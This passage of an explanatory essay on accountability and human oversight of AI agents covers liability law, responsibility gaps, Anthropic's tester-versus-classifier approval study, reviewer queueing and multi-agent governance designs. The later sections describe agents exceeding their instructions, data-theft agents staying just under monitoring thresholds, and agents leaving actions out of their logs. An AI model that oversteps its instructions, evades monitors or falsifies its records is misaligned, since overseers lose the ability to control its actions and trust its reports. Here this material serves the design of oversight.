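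SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't stop a Californian university from letting an agent reject job applicants, although discrimination law would still apply. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

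### Singapore's guidance, and the position in December 2026

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises its advice as limiting risks through design, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and enabling users to take responsibility. The framework combines human approval at selected points with the power to intervene and a clear allocation of responsibility. It is voluntary, but existing law still applies to whatever a company's agents do.

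The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has more specific guidance, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework. "Runtime" means while an agent is working. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB says the framework covers how to authorise agents' actions, record them and refer them to a person. Records matter for liability as well as safety, since a bank that can't reconstruct who authorised a payment will struggle to show who is responsible for it. The executive also argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. An approver who can't evaluate the requests controls very little risk, so the bank would have to justify the role on other grounds.

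Liability after an accident mostly comes from older, more general laws. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by unlawful use of their data. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer may have to pay for injury, property damage or lost data caused by a defect, even if nobody was negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability under either law does not depend on whether a human approved the action.

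| Rule | What it demands | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Enacted, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person check | Two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Enacted, but applies only from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person decides, or can intervene where an exception allows automation | In force |
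| California SB 947 | A person corroborates a dismissal based primarily on software | Enacted, but applies only from July 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Approval at chosen points, controls and accountable people | Voluntary guidance |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's runtime framework | Authorisation, records and referral to a person | Guidance for financial institutions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer pays for harm from defective software | Covers products marketed after 9 December |

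### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Someone can be legally liable without being to blame, but people usually also want to know who was at fault. We normally blame someone only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine both conditions, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what the machine will do. He called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow later applied the argument to autonomous weapons.

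As Tibebu and Shemtaga recount, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. If an agent leaks a student's medical note, there may be nobody who deserves blame (a culpability gap) and nobody who can explain to the student why it happened (a moral accountability gap). If a public body ran the agent, officials may be unable to account for the leak to citizens (a public accountability gap). Perhaps nobody thought it was their job to prevent the leak (an active responsibility gap). These gaps have different remedies. A log might help explain the leak without making anyone culpable, while making someone responsible for prevention could stop it from happening. Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga class him with those who expect existing institutions to cope with the remaining uncertainty.

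The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified a different danger, that a human operator with little real control will take the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Operators who believed the valve was shut then made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame.

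An approver who had no way to recognise a harmful action isn't culpable for approving it, so the responsibility gap remains. But his name is in the log, which makes him easy to blame. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve 400 payments a day and shows him only the amount and the recipient. If he approves a fraudulent one, the manager who set the quota and the designer who left out the invoice had more control over the outcome than he did. An investigation should establish what the approver could see, how long he had and whether he could refuse without penalty. An organisation that can't give satisfactory answers should redesign or remove the approval, and in either case assign responsibility to someone with the power to change the system.

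### When a decentralised organisation breaks the law

Finding that person is harder when no company runs the system. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), token holders vote on the rules, and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, carry out the results automatically. Ooki DAO, for example, controlled software for trading with borrowed money. bZeroX, the company that built the software, transferred control of it to the DAO in 2021. The company's founders had told members that the transfer would put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

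The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for offering trading without the required registration and failing to check customers' identities. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through a help chat box on its website and posted a notice in its online forum. Industry groups objected that a DAO could not be sued. Judge William Orrick disagreed and treated it as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that ordered it to pay $643,542, stop its trading business and take down its website.

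The default judgment was against the DAO as a group and left open whether individual voters would have to pay. It is also weak authority because nobody argued the other side. In an earlier $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its two founders, the CFTC had held the founders personally liable as members of the association because they held tokens and had voted with them. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought the approach would discourage people from taking part in governance. In a separate case, users who had lost money in a theft sued the same DAO and several of its token holders. In 2023, a federal judge allowed them to argue that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, where each partner can be liable for the whole debt. That ruling decided only whether the claim could proceed.

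The cases suggest that decentralisation can expose more people to liability instead of removing it. A DAO can reduce this risk by registering as a legal entity. Wyoming, for example, has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. Claimants can then sue the entity itself, and members can normally lose only what they have put in.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a DAO in which AI agents vote. An agent isn't a legal person, so a court would look for the people who deployed it, profited from it or could have stopped it. If the group leader gave her agent tokens and let it vote, she might be held responsible for decisions she never read.

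### Testing the Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga make the stronger claim that once agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can be both fair and complete, and they offer a mathematical proof. The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent. For example, the group leader's agent proposes a schedule, a collaborator's agent responds, and the leader revises her instructions after seeing the response, so she and the two agents form a loop.

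They require a fair and complete division to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what she did and what she knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is large enough to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human would do and what its own policy recommends, that a participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if she affects it, and that the feedback loop settles into a single stable state.

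To measure an agent's autonomy, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two fractions: how often it acts outside what its human would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the agents in these loops. The central step of the proof is that nobody in a loop can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which falls short of 100% when

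Λ > 1 − 1/n

This threshold, the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.667 for a loop of three. In one of their examples, a trading firm has a Λ of 0.621, so each member of the loop can bear up to 37.9% of the responsibility. Together they can bear up to 113.7%, which covers all of it. If Λ rises to 0.7, each can bear at most 30%, and 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better audit trails wouldn't help, because they record what happened without changing what anyone could foresee. If people review the agents' work but the agents don't adapt to their responses, there is no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that a fair and complete division always exists.

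The proof's central step fails in a simple case. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, a leak and no leak, and both depend only on the three members of the loop. Each member's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100%, but when Λ is 0.7, the proof limits each probability to 30%, so they can add up to at most 60%. The error is to infer that someone who can't predict an agent's choices can't predict the result either. The group leader may not know how two agents will word their messages but still know that 99% of the messages will be harmless.

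Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a fair and complete division of responsibility exists below the threshold requires the participants' probabilities to add up to at least 100%. They take this requirement from a principle of legal causation, but it doesn't hold for rare harms. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaking a draft, and the group leader and the supplier both know it. Under the foreseeability condition, they can bear at most 2% of the responsibility between them, even if the agent has little autonomy and there is no loop. By the same rule, a driver who runs a red light with a 1% chance of killing someone could bear only 1% of the responsibility for the death. Courts instead ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken precautions.

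Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. The simulations calculated the shortfall with the formula from the proof, so they couldn't have revealed an error in it.

So the theorem doesn't establish a threshold that an organisation could use. It shows only that if a person's responsibility is limited to what she could foresee, the individual shares for some harms will add up to less than the whole, which is again the responsibility gap.

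Assigning liability in advance to an accountable owner avoids the gap, because the owner answers for the harm whatever each party's share would have been. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that naming one overseer can satisfy completeness, but object that it abandons attributability and foreseeability if the overseer had no influence on the outcome. This objection is good when the overseer is an approver who signs whatever he receives, but much weaker when the owner is the company that chose the agent, set its operating limits and deployed it. Those decisions affected the outcome, but the model omits them because they came before the events it covers.

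The law already drops the foreseeability condition in some cases. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it didn't know about. These rules determine who must compensate the victim and give that party a reason to prevent future accidents, without requiring a finding that it deserves blame. For this to work with AI agents, the owner must have the authority to change or stop the agent and enough money or insurance to pay for the harm. A junior employee who approves payments usually has neither.

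## Making human approval effective

An approver protects people only if they notice harmful requests and refuse them. Software development offers the best chance to measure how often that happens, because coding agents ask for permission many times an hour. In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", a program called a classifier decides which actions to permit and which to block.

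### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

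Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many harmless requests. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

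Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows what a person adds to the classifier. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers refused 6, or about 5%. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

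These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits commercially when customers let its agent work longer without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic's article also gives no rate of wrong refusals for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

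The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in his post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than constantly asking users to click. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that a live service runs on).

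Figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of single permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The 3% doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Users may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that users think about plans but approve single prompts without much thought.

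According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that they have moved from approving each step to supervising. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't mean they interrupt the steps that matter.

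Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

### How the automatic reviewer works

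Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system, in which read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead without review. The user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length, but only about the actions the first flagged.

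In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage therefore removes nearly all the unnecessary interruptions, but it also causes more misses. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

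The miss rate depends heavily on the actions tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far more misses than Anthropic did, using deliberately ambiguous tasks. It attributes the difference to the workload and doesn't present its results as contradicting Anthropic's figures. An organisation therefore can't assume that a vendor's published miss rate holds for its own agents.

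In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. The user has an advantage over the classifier here because she knows what she meant. Anthropic accepted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, but the later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully.

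When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the same work. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands control back to the user. Anthropic first made this mode the default on some of its plans, and it is now the default on all of them, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users therefore no longer routinely approve each action. In October 2026, Anthropic announced plans to extend the mode to most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams.

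### Automation bias and rare errors

Fatigue builds up over a session, but automation bias can affect even the first request, because people rely on the machine's output instead of checking for themselves. This can lead to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a group leader might overlook a confidential passage because her agent's checker didn't flag it. It can also lead to errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. The group leader might decline a colleague's invitation because the agent labelled it as spam, even though she recognises the name.

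Reviewers are especially likely to miss rare errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer collects clues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Suppose a clue, such as an unfamiliar recipient, appears in 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If one request in ten is harmful, 64% of the requests with this clue are harmful. If one in a thousand is harmful, only 1.6% of them are. A reviewer who relies on this clue and refuses only requests that are more likely harmful than not will stop 80% of the harmful requests in the first case and none in the second, even though he is equally good at noticing the clue in both.

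That reviewer isn't lazy, but his rule is wrong because it ignores how much harm an action could do. If a harmful request would cost $50,000, a 1.6% chance of harm means an expected loss of about $790, which justifies several minutes of checking. Reviewers therefore need more than "refuse if it looks wrong". They need instructions to be more suspicious when an action could do more harm. For example, "telephone the supplier before approving any change of bank details" works even when nearly every such change is genuine.

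Reviewers also lose concentration over long periods, and those who see only harmless requests get no practice at recognising harmful ones. As an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer therefore tends to become worse at catching the failures that remain.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, others insisted that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest called for "meaningful" oversight. He concluded that most of the evidence was against all three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition, for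 example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several American jurisdictions overrode algorithms that advised them on releasing defendants, they often detained people whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

Green's second argument is that if reviewers can't correct a bad system, requiring human review gives officials a reason to adopt it anyway. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence, and that the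 court's doubts remain if it is allowed to.

The rule also moves blame downwards, so the law itself helps to create a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators have caught automated systems' errors, and researchers are learning which conditions help. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control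 his own actions, and want to prevent the harm. The clerk who approves 400 payments a day and sees only the amount and the recipient doesn't know enough to meet the second condition, even if he is conscientious.

Gaube and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, turn such conditions into a template that organisations can fill in. They add that the person who checks individual outputs needs support from others who look for patterns over weeks and can retrain or withdraw the system. When they applied the template to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. This shows that the template can expose flaws in a design, though not that the resulting oversight reduces harm.

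These replies weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they largely don't answer his point about legitimacy. Even a perfect reviewer would only make a system work as intended, which doesn't help if the system shouldn't be used at all. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let the algorithm decide alone.

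Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which are hard to check when a decision is due. An agent's command to delete a database is easier to assess, so approval could work better for agents. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, so an organisation shouldn't assume that it does. Green's demand for evidence applies to companies as well as government agencies. A company shouldn't count its reviewers as a safeguard until it has measured how many harmful requests they stop. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight by reviewers who can't in practice exercise independent judgement.

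### How many reviewers

One common reason for that incapacity is that reviewers receive more requests than they have time to handle. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each agent takes 20 actions an hour, and the software sends 10% of those actions to a person. The reviewers then receive 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, these take 200 minutes of work, enough to occupy 3.3 people working without a break. Three reviewers can handle only 90 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 80 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait almost an hour for review.

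Four reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour, which looks like ample capacity. The table shows the average time a request waits before a reviewer opens it, calculated with a standard queueing formula. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than two minutes to review while others take less.

| Requests an hour | Share of four reviewers' capacity | Average wait |
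|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 11 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If four reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour, a 15% increase from 100 requests an hour to 115 makes the wait more than five times as long, because reviewers can't use quiet minutes to work on requests that haven't arrived yet. Suppose ten extra requests arrive at once. At 100 requests an hour, the reviewers have room for 20 more an hour, so they clear the extra ten in half an hour. At 115, they have room for only five more, so clearing the ten takes two hours, and another burst may well arrive in that time. Requests from agents can be more bunched together than random arrivals, because one broken service can make many agents ask for help at the same moment.

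At 100 requests an hour, a fifth reviewer would cut the average wait from two minutes to about 24 seconds. Staffing five desks day and night takes 840 hours of work a week, or 24 people working 35 hours each. Cutting the share of actions that need review from 10% to 5% would save more than any improvement in the staff schedule.

Reviewers under pressure can also shorten the queue by skimming. If they spend 30 seconds on each request instead of two minutes, one person can handle all 100 an hour and the wait nearly disappears. A manager who tracks only waiting times would think the process had improved. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Even at the planned pace, each of the four reviewers reads 50 requests in two hours. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen that many prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.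 The figure may not carry over because the work is different, but the company should check whether its own reviewers' performance drops during a shift and rotate them if it does.

### Designing the approval step

The first step is to send people fewer requests, preferably by starting with removing the agent's ability to do harm. If an agent can't reach the customer database, for example, no one has to decide whether to let it change a record. Willison responded to Anthropic's results by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause damage.

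An automatic check can then narrow down what remains. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. It would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. If the software sent only these to a person, the reviewer would read about 480 requests instead of 100,000, and about one in six would be harmful instead of one in a thousand. The reviewer would never see the 17 missed harmful actions, so the organisation should also examine a random sample of the permitted actions.

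A reviewer who can overrule the classifier with one click may undo its work. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who didn't know the classifier's verdicts approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. A warning might have made them more careful, but automation bias gives little reason to rely on warnings alone. Overruling a block should therefore take more effort than accepting it, for example by requiring a written reason or a second person's agreement. Some blocks should be impossible for the reviewer to overrule. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

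Organisations can also have a person approve a whole plan instead of each step. A group leader might approve a plan to book a room for a workshop, invite twelve named people and spend up to $500. She can judge the purpose and limits together, which would be hard to do across forty separate prompts. The software must then compare each action with the plan and ask her again if the agent wants to invite a thirteenth person. Without that comparison, she has approved only what the agent said it would do, which may differ from what it does. An irreversible step in the plan may still need separate approval just before the agent takes it, because the facts may have changed.

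The content of an approval request matters as much as its timing. It should include the exact file, account or recipient affected, the agent's reason for acting, the worst likely consequence and whether anyone can undo it. A fluent justification from the agent is less useful and may do harm. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Reviewers should therefore be able to check the request against an independent source, such as the supplier's original invoice. Green also sees promise in having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. This takes longer, so it suits a few serious decisions better than a hundred requests an hour.

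When unanswered requests lead to refusal or a safe state, an overloaded team causes delays that managers notice rather than unreviewed actions that they might miss. The agent shouldn't be able to resubmit the same request repeatedly, since that would add to the queue that caused the time-out. The log should record time-outs separately from refusals, because otherwise a team that answers no requests will appear to have refused them all.

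Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling reviewers explicitly that they may override the system, training them with cases known to be wrong, and making sure that refusing doesn't damage their careers when managers measure output. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of completed payments has a reason to approve doubtful ones.

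None of these steps guarantees that reviewers will notice a harmful request, so the organisation has to test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the industry consortium MLCommons, recommends occasionally planting wrong requests among the real ones. The software intercepts a planted request even if the reviewer approves it, so the test does no damage. The share of planted requests that reviewers refuse is an estimate of h in the review formula.

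A few planted cases aren't enough to measure reliably how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 9 out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to between 79% and 96%. The company with 50 agents sends its reviewers 800 requests in an eight-hour day. If it replaced one in 200 with a planted case, it would have 50 results after about two and a half working weeks. Getting 50 results for each reviewer would take four times as long.

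Planted cases have to resemble the errors the agent really makes. Reviewers who spot every misspelt company name may still miss a correct name with the wrong account number. The tests also raise the detection rate they measure, because seeing wrong requests more often keeps reviewers alert. That is useful while the tests continue, but an organisation that stops them shouldn't expect the rate to last. It is fair to tell reviewers that tests take place, though not when, and to show them straight away what they missed.

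Between tests, ordinary records give early warning of careless review. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. No single number is conclusive, except in extreme cases such as reviewers approving ten-page contracts in four seconds, which shows they aren't reading them. A refusal rate of 3% could mean that the agent is good or that nobody is reading its proposals, so a low rate is reassuring only when reviewers also catch most of the planted cases. A minimum quota of refusals would only push reviewers into rejecting harmless requests.

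If the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and calls on a person only when it needs help, even if its settings require approval for every important action. They add that an agent with no human approval may be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback, provided that software keeps it within its operating limits and its safe state has passed testing.

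## Building rules that agents enforce among themselves

An organisation can keep its own agent within operating limits because it controls the software around the agent, but it has no such control over someone else's agent. Suppose the group leader has recorded forty confidential interviews, and her agent hires another company's agent to transcribe them. She can't set that agent's limits or read its logs. It could return perfect transcripts and also sell a copy of the recordings.

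When one agent hires another, requiring approval from the first agent's owner wouldn't help much, because she knows no more about the second agent than her own agent does. A self-governing system is meant to supply the missing information and some consequences for cheating. It has to identify the second agent's owner, put the terms of the job into a form that software can apply, and monitor the work. It also needs penalties, a record of past conduct, a way to settle disputes, a way to change bad rules, and an emergency stop.

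Three designs cover most of these parts. ETHOS, proposed by Chaffer and colleagues, would put every agent in a global registry that developers, regulators, users and others would govern by vote. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides power as a constitution does, with agents writing rules, software carrying them out and humans judging breaches. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind proposes markets for agents with a controlled boundary around them, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues) adds layers of defence. ETHOS and AgentCity both run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy so that no single party can rewrite it. The DeepMind markets could use one for some purposes.

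### Hiring a stranger

The group leader's agent first needs to identify who is responsible for the transcription agent. Both AgentCity and the DeepMind markets tie each agent to an owner, and any agent it creates has the same owner. Without that rule, a company could have its agent create a second agent to sell the recordings, then deny any connection to it. The DeepMind markets also verify the owner's legal identity before the agent may enter.

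Knowing who owns an agent doesn't show whether it does good work. ETHOS would issue certificates as "soulbound tokens", which an agent can't transfer, and a smart contract would revoke them after a breach. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes signed digital credentials that work much like job references. A marketplace could certify that the transcription agent has completed 500 jobs. The group leader's agent could check the signature without contacting the marketplace, but it would still have to trust the marketplace's record.

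Under ETHOS, an agent's risk tier determines how much checking it receives. Chaffer and colleagues would ban agents that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those used for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, for example in medicine or the courts, would face audits and continuous monitoring. Moderate-risk agents, such as workplace tools, would have to meet disclosure and privacy rules, while the makers of minimal-risk agents would certify their own products. The group leader's agent is a personal assistant, which ETHOS counts as minimal-risk, so its maker would certify it even though it can read students' medical notes. Chaffer and colleagues accept that the tiers may oversimplify. Sorting individual actions instead of whole agents would avoid treating access to medical notes as minimal-risk.

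The terms of the job then go into a smart contract. In AgentCity, agents first vote on how to divide a project into tasks, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality threshold. Other agents bid for the tasks, and software scores each bid by the formula

0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget)

Reputation and fit (how well the agent's skills match the task) both range from 0 to 1. If the budget is $1,000, an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a perfect fit scores 0.58 with a bid of $900. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so even with a perfect fit it has to bid less than $300 to beat that score. This protects buyers from unknown agents but makes it hard for good newcomers to get started.

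Price competition can also discourage spending on safety. If the transcription company spends money on security, it has to charge more than a careless rival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge a premium, though they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

### Watching the work and judging it

When the transcription agent finishes, AgentCity requires it to submit a digital fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates the work. If the agent later altered the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. Another program compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the task if the difference is too large. For valuable tasks, several agents can do the same work so that software can compare the results, and contested results go to a person.

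These checks can catch a bad transcript, but they would probably miss the sale of the recordings. The transcription agent could copy the recordings on its owner's computers and leave that out of the log, and the fingerprint would then protect an incomplete record. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their checks can't show what happens inside an agent's software or detect a malicious program before it acts.

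The designs also differ on how much agents should know about the monitoring. AgentCity publishes its rules for anyone to inspect. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues want to keep secret what exactly triggers intervention, because an agent that knows the limit can stay just below it. For example, if an alarm sounds when an agent copies more than 100 files an hour, an agent stealing data can avoid it by copying 99. Publishing the rules but hiding the alarm settings would meet both concerns, as long as an independent auditor can inspect the settings.

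After the job, AgentCity updates the agent's reputation by taking a weighted average of the old reputation and the latest score, with weights that humans set. Suppose the old reputation counts for 90%. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that is caught cheating, and scores zero, drops only to 0.81. It would need six consecutive zeros to fall below a newcomer's 0.5. A slow average protects honest agents from one bad score, but it also lets an agent build trust on small jobs and then use it to commit a large theft. Reputation therefore has to be combined with penalties that take effect after a single serious breach.

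If the group leader's agent claims that the company sold the recordings, someone has to decide whether it did. Under ETHOS, verifiers with good reputations would examine the record, and a smart contract would carry out their decision, for example by imposing a fine. AgentCity gives the decision to an Override Panel of at least five people, who may not judge cases involving their own agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes three stages. AI overseers flag suspicious behaviour, automated adjudicators can hold a payment while they gather evidence, and human experts decide the most complex, novel or serious cases.

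### Where people keep authority

None of the three designs requires a person to approve each hire. People keep authority over other decisions, and the designs disagree about which.

| Decision | ETHOS | AgentCity | Google DeepMind's markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting an agent | Stakeholders vote on high-risk agents | People write the entry rules, and a "clerk" agent applies them | The market admits certified agents with verified owners |
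| Writing the rules | Stakeholders vote, and experts' votes may count for more | People write the basic and procedural rules, and agents write the contracts for tasks | The market's designers and regulators set the rules, and agents agree terms within them |
| Judging a breach | Verifiers and software, with some cases passed to people | The human panel | AI first, then human experts for the hardest cases |
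| Stopping agents | Software freezes an agent or revokes its certificate | Software freezes a suspect task, and the panel can freeze or release any operation | Software slows or halts trading, and authorised overseers can stop agents |

AgentCity's agents can legislate only on how to divide the work and on what terms. Humans set the minimum stakes, the reputation formula and the thresholds for a freeze. Ruan and Zhang describe this as control over what work gets done, without control over the rules of evaluation. The limit is sensible, since an agent that could rewrite its own reputation formula would have a reason to do so. Four clerk agents register members, run debates, supply evidence to voters and turn decisions into contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy, so whoever runs them has a good deal of central power.

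The DeepMind markets are the least decentralised of the three, because agents trade freely but people make and enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues keep routine trade fast by placing human checks at the market's boundary, before a payment or an outside message affects the real world. The group leader's agent could hire a transcriber inside the market without asking her, but would need approval to send the transcripts to a publisher.

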